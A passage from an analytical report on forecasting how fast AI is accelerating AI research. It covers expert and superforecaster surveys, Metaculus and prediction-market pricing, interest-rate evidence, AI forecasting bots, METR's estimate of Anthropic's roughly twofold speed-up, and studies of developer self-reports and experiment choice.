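Both groups gave bolder forecasts about tiny companies. The institute asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Such companies would be striking evidence that AI can replace staff, unless investors were betting on famous founders.

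Hiring is even more ambiguous. People with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected a share of 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the economy.

The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing power for AI could grow much faster than total capacity. Even so, the forecasts fit the pilot participants' view that an acceleration would have to come mainly from better methods.

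### Wave 8 and the dates for AGI

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* measured changes of mind with a repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI, as its title might suggest. Panellists placed AI on a ten-point scale of technologies, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

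Among people who answered both times, the experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

The institute asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

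The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These dates also depend on when the panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first does. As with HLMI, AI research could speed up well before AGI arrives.

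Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave it a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. This implies that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take around three years to double again. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026. The experts may have had a reason to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Either way, their forecast is hard to reconcile with AI research that keeps accelerating.

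The wave also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary doesn't include the answers. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists assumed either slow or rapid progress by 2030 and forecast the consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 2% chance under slow progress, and 10% under rapid progress, of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. For 2030, the forecasts were 0.08% and 1%. The institute's headline of a roughly fivefold increase fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also uses a rapid-progress scenario, for outcomes such as economic growth. These forecasts are about the effects of very capable AI,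 not about how likely AI is to speed up its own development.

### Whom to believe when the groups differ

In LEAP's first three waves, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The huge gap over social consequences in the pilot is therefore not typical. It may be partly due to the kind of expert the pilot recruited, because people who expect AI to transform the world may be drawn to forecasting it, as they are to AI companies. In Wave 9, superforecasters and a broader group of experts forecast a much less extreme event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave it a higher probability (70%) than the experts did (62%).

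Superforecasters have a record of assigning accurate probabilities to uncertain events, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that their accuracy persisted over several years. They are also less likely than AI experts to have built a career on AI being important. But they earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where they can usually start from how often similar events have happened. They can't do that here because no technology has automated its own research before.

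Experts are better placed than superforecasters to judge whether a benchmark captures the hard parts of research, or whether a new training method is likely to keep working. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, though those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. For recent AI progress specifically, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated its pace by more than experts did.

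On the ten-point impact scale, the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months because superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. This suggests that the events of those months surprised superforecasters more, which somewhat favours the experts' earlier view. It doesn't show that the experts' new view is right, since both groups were still moving in the same direction.

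How much the choice of group matters depends on the decision. An 8% and a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration would both justify preparing for one. For the pilot's extreme events, a government that believed the superforecasters might reasonably do very little, while one that believed the experts would treat the events as urgent. Averaging the groups' medians of 0.5% and 18% gives about 9%, which represents neither view and hides what they disagree about. Evidence on how fast power stations and factories could expand with the help of very capable AI would be more useful than the average, because the superforecasters' doubts rest partly on physical limits to that expansion.

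## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

No well-traded prediction market directly covers how much AI is speeding up AI research. The closest questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets have attracted a few hundred forecasters at most, and some only two or three traders. These sites could otherwise be the best place to watch opinion about AI research change from week to week, because users can revise a forecast within minutes of a news story, whereas LEAP's panellists answer when the institute sends them a survey.

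### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes how the forecasting site combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction". This is the median of their current forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. For example, if three users entered 10% last year and two entered 60% this week, the ordinary median is 10%. If each new forecast counts twice, four of the seven votes are for 60%, so the median rises to 60%. (Metaculus uses a different formula for the weights.) The weighting lets the prediction respond to news even if many users never update their forecasts.

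After a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest. It also gives every user one vote, no matter how confident they are. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that an expert's forecast therefore counts no more than a guess. But the rule also limits the influence of people who are confident and wrong.

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question. They declare it ambiguous if the facts are too unclear and annul it if the question is faulty. Either way, nobody receives a score, so someone who correctly predicted a speed-up that a company then kept secret might get no credit. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide the answer. METR's pilot had only a hypothetical panel of this kind.

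Metaculus forecasters are generally unpaid, according to a commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, though some tournaments offer prizes. They decide whether to take part and which questions to answer. Some are AI researchers, but presumably not many, so a community prediction is not equivalent to a survey of the field.

### How trades become a price

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets. A trader who gives an event a 70% chance expects to profit from any "yes" contract that costs less than 70 cents, and one who gives it a 50% chance expects to profit from any "no" contract that costs less than 50 cents. Their purchases push the price towards a level where neither side expects to profit from buying more.

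In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered "yes" on a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion at 68.3 cents and "no" at 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, so a trader whose own estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade. The site displayed the midpoint of that range, 65.5%. Trading volume for the whole market was about $319,000.

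Manifold uses play money, written Ṁ, and offers new users Ṁ1,000. Its market *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* is about coding ability and takes its deadline from a 2025 scenario in which AI agents automate AI research. A single Ṁ10 purchase moved the market's price from 39% to 45%.

Prediction markets in general attract plenty of money. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, puts Kalshi's trading in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, argue from the history of sports betting that most customers "just wanna gamble". Gamblers don't necessarily make prices less accurate, since better-informed traders can profit by correcting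 them, but this correction happens only if such traders take part.

### The questions closest to AI research

Two Metaculus questions are about how quickly superintelligence will follow weak AGI, a modest form of AGI. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the first superintelligent AI, and *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) is about the first superintelligent "oracle". Each will resolve to the number of months between the two events. A gap of a few months would suggest that AI had greatly sped up AI research, but neither question covers the cause of the gap.

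Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* is the closest question to one about automated research. The AI must do the work better than "the average human AI researcher not using AI". It must be able to do everything such a researcher does, including coming up with ideas, brainstorming with coworkers, debugging and writing papers, but only in one specialty, such as interpretability. This is a much lower bar than the one for the superhuman AI researcher, which has to beat the best people.

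Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* sets criteria for recursive self-improvement. One AI system must choose and make changes to its own training, design or operation, and gain at least 5% on a standardized benchmark. It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention in between, and an independent party must verify the result. Three gains of 5% compound to about 16%, so a system could qualify without speeding up the field much. The criteria also exclude a company where people and AI together double the pace of progress.

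Two more Manifold questions, both based on Metaculus questions, depend on what a company reports about its own models. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* uses a category from OpenAI's safety framework, and *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* uses a threshold for machine-learning research from Google's framework. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what the companies will choose to test and disclose.

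| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 32.6 months | October 2025 | 332 forecasters |
| Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | 22.4 months | October 2025 | 240 forecasters |
| AI better than the average AI researcher | 60% before 2030 | March 2026 | 44 traders, about Ṁ3,800 |
| Three self-improvement cycles | 26% before October 2027 | March 2026 | 2 traders, Ṁ189 |
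| OpenAI reports "High" | 31% "before H1 2027" | December 2025 | 3 traders, Ṁ870 |
| Google reports "Autonomy level 1" | 37% "before H1 2027" | October 2025 | 4 traders, Ṁ570 |

All of these figures are from before November 2026, so they don't reflect METR's estimate for Anthropic.

The median on the question by casens was 42.2 months in November 2024, with 283 forecasters. By July 2025 it had fallen to 29.9 months, with a very wide spread. The Metaculus community gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than 50 years and a 1% chance to a gap of less than about a day. The median then rose to 32.6 months in October. It therefore shows no steady trend toward or away from belief in a fast takeoff, and part of the change may come from the 49 forecasters who joined.

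In November 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance that AI would be better than the average AI researcher before 2030 at 72%. Four months later, they put it at 60%. Over that period, the number of traders rose from 42 to 44 and the total traded rose by roughly Ṁ250, a quarter of what Manifold offers each new user, so the drop is very weak evidence of how informed people's beliefs changed over the winter. Traders priced the market on self-improvement cycles even less carefully. They gave "before December 2029" and "before December 2030" the same 50% chance, which implies that the milestone has no chance of arriving in the year between.

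Broader questions attract more forecasters. By late October 2025, about 1,800 people on Metaculus had forecast the date of the first general AI system. The median was June 2033, and the middle 50% ranged from October 2028 to June 2045.

### Trouble with wording

Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Several examples of wording in the markets on AI research could mislead a forecaster. "Before H1 2027" literally means by the end of December 2026, but a trader could easily read it as by the end of June 2027. In December 2025 the price for OpenAI reporting "High" before H1 2026 was 16%, which seems a lot for an event that, read literally, had only a few weeks left to happen.

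The coding market was inspired by a scenario about automated AI research. After trading had begun, its creator clarified that an AI agent counts only if it can replace any human developer in all their technical work, except work specific to AI research.

Announcements are also hard to define. An AI decides the rules of Manifold's *AI singularity props*, and a trader had to ask it what counts as a company "announcing AGI". A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, covers whether the system that resolves Metaculus's general-AI question will deserve to be called general AI. Its price was 76%, and its creator will settle it by personal judgement.

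### Why long-dated prices mislead

Even a clear question with plenty of traders can have a misleading price if the answer is years away. Suppose an event four years off has a 1% chance of happening, and "yes" costs 5 cents. A trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and has a 99% chance of receiving a dollar. The expected payout is 99 cents, a gain of about 4% over four years, or 1% a year. If a savings account pays 4% a year, traders can earn more there than by correcting the price.

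A trader buying "no" would earn 4% a year only if it cost less than about 85 cents. The price of "yes" could therefore stay as high as 15 cents even if every trader thought the event had a 1% chance of happening. The same reasoning applies to buyers of "yes", so there is a range of prices that no trader has a good reason to correct.

| Chance that traders actually believe | Range of "yes" prices that can persist for an event four years away |
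|---|---|
| 1% | 1–15 cents |
| 20% | 17–32 cents |
| 50% | 43–57 cents |
| 90% | 77–91 cents |

Prediction market prices tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, because correcting them ties up traders' money until the question resolves. The error shrinks as the deadline approaches, so a price can drift from 15% to 1% without anyone changing their mind. A market can avoid most of this by paying interest on money tied up in open bets. Traders may also sell early if they expect others to correct the price soon. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its users stake no money, but it also gives them little reward for waiting. Its two questions about superintelligence are scheduled to resolve in 2200 and 2300, although both could resolve much sooner.

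Bets on an intelligence explosion have another problem: winnings would be worthless to a trader who had died, and might be worth little to one whom AI had made rich. One trader in the coding market wrote, "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." If a trader gives an explosion a 50% chance but thinks a dollar would be worth only half as much to them afterwards, a fair price for "yes" is 33 cents. If a dollar would be worth a tenth as much, the fair price is 9 cents. This effect lowers the price, whereas locked-up money tends to raise the price of a long shot, so a reader who sees 10% can't tell which effect is larger.

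### What interest rates imply

If direct bets on AI are unreliable, much larger markets might contain a forecast indirectly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked for one in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. ("EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.)

The argument is that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them, or to make them so much richer that an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In either case borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates should rise well before the AI arrives. In a simple version of the standard model, the real rate is people's impatience plus the yearly risk of death plus the growth rate of consumption. With 1% impatience and a negligible risk of death, the rate is 3% if consumption grows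 2% a year and 31% if it grows 30%.

Real rates on long-term bonds were below 2% at the start of 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or bond markets were badly wrong.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI than against a substantial risk of it. If lenders think there is a 50% chance that AI will make the repayment on a 30-year bond worthless to them, through death or abundance, they will pay only half as much for the bond, which raises its yield by about 2.3 percentage points. At a 20% chance, the yield rises by about 0.7 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of inflation policy or government borrowing. Shorter bonds are more informative about early dates, because the same 50% chance would add about seven points to the yield on a ten-year bond.

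One reply is that most bond investors have never seriously considered transformative AI, so bond prices can't reflect their views on it. An investor who has considered it could bet on higher rates, but might have to wait years for the rest of the market to agree. This objection is weaker than the one about worthless winnings, because a bet on rates pays off when other investors change their minds, which may happen while money still matters.

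Another reply is that people might not save less. Someone who expects AI to take their job may save more, to own part of the economy when wages disappear. The same fear would make a winning bet on AI more valuable to them. Also, not everyone would share in the growth, and the people who own most of the bonds may not be the ones who spend more.

The larger difficulty with using interest rates to forecast AI R&D is that they respond to the whole economy. AI research could become three times as fast with little effect on anyone's consumption for years. Borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates even if no lender expected an intelligence explosion.

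### AI forecasters join in

Metaculus has compared teams of AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters since 2024. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

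One team may still have been moderately better than the other, because the margin of error, estimated from the p-value, is about six points in either direction. Most of the earlier gaps were far larger, so the bots' improvement is hard to dismiss. Humans still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten.

The questions were also quite unlike a forecast of AI R&D. In the spring contest, Metaculus asked 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Alexander thinks human and AI forecasters both do unusually badly on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, within the year, and it did. So when human and AI forecasts of AI progress agree, both may just be wrong in the same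 way.

Metaculus (2026) lets bots compete, but not win prizes, in the Metaculus Cup, a popular contest intended mainly for people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot finished the spring Cup 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 who took part most fully. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that another bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, when bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

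Metaculus leaves bots out of its community predictions by default. One reason to exclude them is their weaker performance. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question. Another reason is that bots built on the same model may give nearly the same answer. If 40 people have a median forecast of 20% and 60 bots using one model all forecast 35%, the combined median is 35%, which reflects a single model's forecast even though it appears to be the judgement of a hundred forecasters.

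Leaving out the bots' accounts doesn't fully prevent this. A person who asks a chatbot for a probability and types it in still counts as a human forecaster, and if many people ask the same chatbot, their forecasts are no longer independent.

An AI forecaster can score well by staying close to the market price while adding almost nothing to it. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark in *The Copier Line* and found that none convincingly beat the price they were given. This complicates the finding in the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which also compares current AI with human forecasts from 2024.

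A market price can't exclude bots in the same way, because it reflects every trade, whether by a bot or a person. Bots that forecast badly do at least lose their owners money. But bots alone are unlikely to correct the prices of distant events, because their owners have as little reason as anyone else to tie up money for four years at 1%.

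## Measuring how much AI has sped up research so far

Scoring a forecast about AI speeding up AI research requires a measurement of the speed-up. The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

### What METR saw

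From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list that also includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up from AI and forecasts for a future model.

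METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls these dates some of the most useful information in the assessment. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so an outsider who goes by release dates sees progress late and incompletely.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the work, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR pointed out that it could lose access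 to companies in future if it criticized the redactions.

### Where the 2x comes from

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) estimates the recent rate at about 29 index points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. That would make the earlier rate about 15 points a year.

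The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because the index puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Stretching the hard end of the scale, where only recent models score well, makes recent progress look faster. Changing the assumption moves the estimate between 1.1x and 2.9x, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

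METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos models, and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a steeper slope fits quite well. A one-off jump adds nothing to next year's progress, so if there was one, extending the 1.9x trend would overestimate future progress.

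The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace of 29 points a year is a speed-up of 1.6x. An earlier baseline might raise the figure, since Epoch AI found that progress across the field had already accelerated in 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

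Most of the METR team settled on an estimate of "about twice", partly because of evidence which Anthropic would not let METR publish. METR added that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose clear goals make the results easy to grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit from its opening summary, which describes Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Epoch AI warns that work on tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much.

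### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so the 80% figure is METR's judgement rather than a measurement.

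Turning "2x overall, 80% from AI" into a speed-up from AI alone requires a rule for dividing the credit. One rule assumes that the speed-ups from AI and from everything else multiply to give 2x. AI then contributes 2^0.8, or 1.74x, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15x. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7x matches this rule.

The other rule assumes that the effects of the causes add up. The pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x. Under the same rule, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2x, and AI then raised it from 1.2x to 2x, a factor of only 1.67. All three numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things.

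The choice of rule matters less than the uncertainty in METR's two inputs. METR is more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than that it caused 80% of it, so the table also includes a 50% share.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part if its share is 50% (multiplying) | AI's part if its share is 80% (multiplying) | AI's part if its share is 80% (adding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x | 1.24x |
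| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x | 1.80x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x | 2.60x |

Also, the 1.9x on the index is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that year. AI's average contribution over the year was presumably smaller.

People dropped some of this uncertainty when they repeated the number. METR's "perhaps about 80 percent" became "the large majority" in the article by Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project. Linch then wrote that METR believes "almost all" of the acceleration is due to AI.

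### What the redactions leave out

METR saw information it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need the measures and estimates to check the 80% figure, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts to judge whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

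Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after the assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

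In August, according to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's risk report described AI's effect on the company's research speed as large but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly exceed 2x already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but an outside reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3x.

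### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy allows this judgment to be based on either expected or observed progress, and Anthropic based it on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

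Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate can both be right because they use different baselines. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that fastest rate was above METR's average, progress could have doubled by METR's measure but not by Anthropic's. How much of the speed-up is due to AI may also matter. By METR's central figures, AI alone has produced a speed-up of 1.7x or 1.8x, less than a doubling, but Cotra interprets the policy as requiring only that the whole doubling be plausibly attributable to AI.

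A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that Anthropic would announce it had met this threshold by the end of 2026 was right, but Anthropic has not announced an observed doubling so far.

### Google's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

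A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

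By that definition, every leading AI company is engaged in recursive self-improvement, and a company can rely on it heavily without improving any faster. If each advance is harder to find than the last, Google may need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The article's mention of more frequent releases is also weak evidence of acceleration. A company that used to release one model a year with a gain of 12 points, and now releases four with gains of three points each, is improving at the same pace. Alternatively, Google's progress may have accelerated during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

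Anthropic may have automated more of its work than Google, but their figures aren't directly comparable because Google's covers code changes and Anthropic's covers research tasks. Google found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so about 12% didn't. At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of R&D work in August with only high-level supervision.

Each company uses its own index and baseline. In METR's alternative analyses, such choices moved the estimate for a single company between 1.1x and 2.9x. At the low end of that range, Anthropic's progress would look nearly as steady as Google's. An outside evaluator has examined Anthropic's claim, but no comparable public assessment of Google exists. Until someone applies the same index and baseline to both companies' internal models, the two reports are poor evidence that AI is speeding up one company and not the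 other.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect than either company's index shows. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Part of the gap between 12x and 2x is expected, because making researchers faster speeds up progress by much less. But there is also good reason to doubt that people can estimate such gains at all.

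*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted AI's effect beforehand and estimated it again afterwards. The researchers also collected forecasts from experts in economics and machine learning.

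| | Change in time per task with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers were slower with AI, but at the end of the study they believed they had been faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but even the low end is far from what anyone had predicted. The outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers' own.

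The trial is no longer good evidence of what AI can do. It tested early-2025 tools on experienced people working in code they already knew, where AI had the least to add. It is still useful as evidence about self-reports, because it compared people's impressions with a measurement of the same work. They estimated their own speed at about one and a half times the true figure. If Anthropic's staff overestimated to the same degree, their 12x would really be 8x. Nobody knows whether the same error applies to them, and it may well be larger for someone who supervises several AI agents at once and no longer remembers how the work went without them.

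METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 suggests that the problem goes beyond those sixteen developers. The median respondent estimated that AI was multiplying the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and, looking back, by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was running. They expected 2.5 in March 2027. The respondents were different people with different jobs, so their estimate for March 2025 may have been right, but they are unlikely to have been better judges than developers who had just finished timing themselves.

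Companies can also introduce errors when they process survey answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one staff survey question as a "no".

Measures of output don't rely on people's memories, but they have other problems. Besides the extra length of AI-written code, Kwa lists two reasons why the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic might exaggerate the gain in research. AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also produce some code just because making it with AI is fun.

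### The trial that developers no longer wanted

METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in a second trial, which began in August 2025. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping developers by then.

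The main problem was that the developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

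A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to three hours each, saving 40% of the time overall. If the developer submits the first five and only one of the others, the trial will find a saving of 20%.

METR therefore thinks its results are probably a lower bound, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

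The method used in the two trials stopped working at about the time the effect became interesting, so the trials don't show that AI went from slowing developers down by 19% to speeding them up by a specific amount. METR has since considered fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it.

### Choosing experiments

Besides fast coding, research requires choosing experiments well, which is especially important because compute is scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill in *TasteVal* (October 2026). AI models and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separated judgement from programming skill.

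Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% of the compute for the same result. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, AI caught up with the best of these experts around mid-2026.

This is the strongest evidence against the view, common among the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024, that AI would help with engineering long before it could plan research. It also matters for the compute bottleneck, because a company that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently effectively has 2.3 times as many chips to run them. Under a rule that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, algorithms would then improve about 1.5 times as fast (the square root of 2.3).

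That calculation is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happened at any company. It assumes that the company's own researchers were no better than the recruited experts, that they handed every choice to the AI, and that the advantage holds for experiments much larger than those tested. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the research problems, whereas a company has to decide which problems are worth using its chips on and may not learn for months whether it chose well.

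AI's scores on laboratory tests of research skills have risen faster than its contribution to real research before. Anthropic reports that AI reproduced about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproducing a result from the original code and data is a prerequisite for research, but it isn't the same as finding something new. TasteVal is much closer to real research, but only data from inside a company can show whether its researchers follow the AI's advice and make more progress as a result.

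### Which questions someone could resolve today

| Question | Who could resolve it now |
|---|---|
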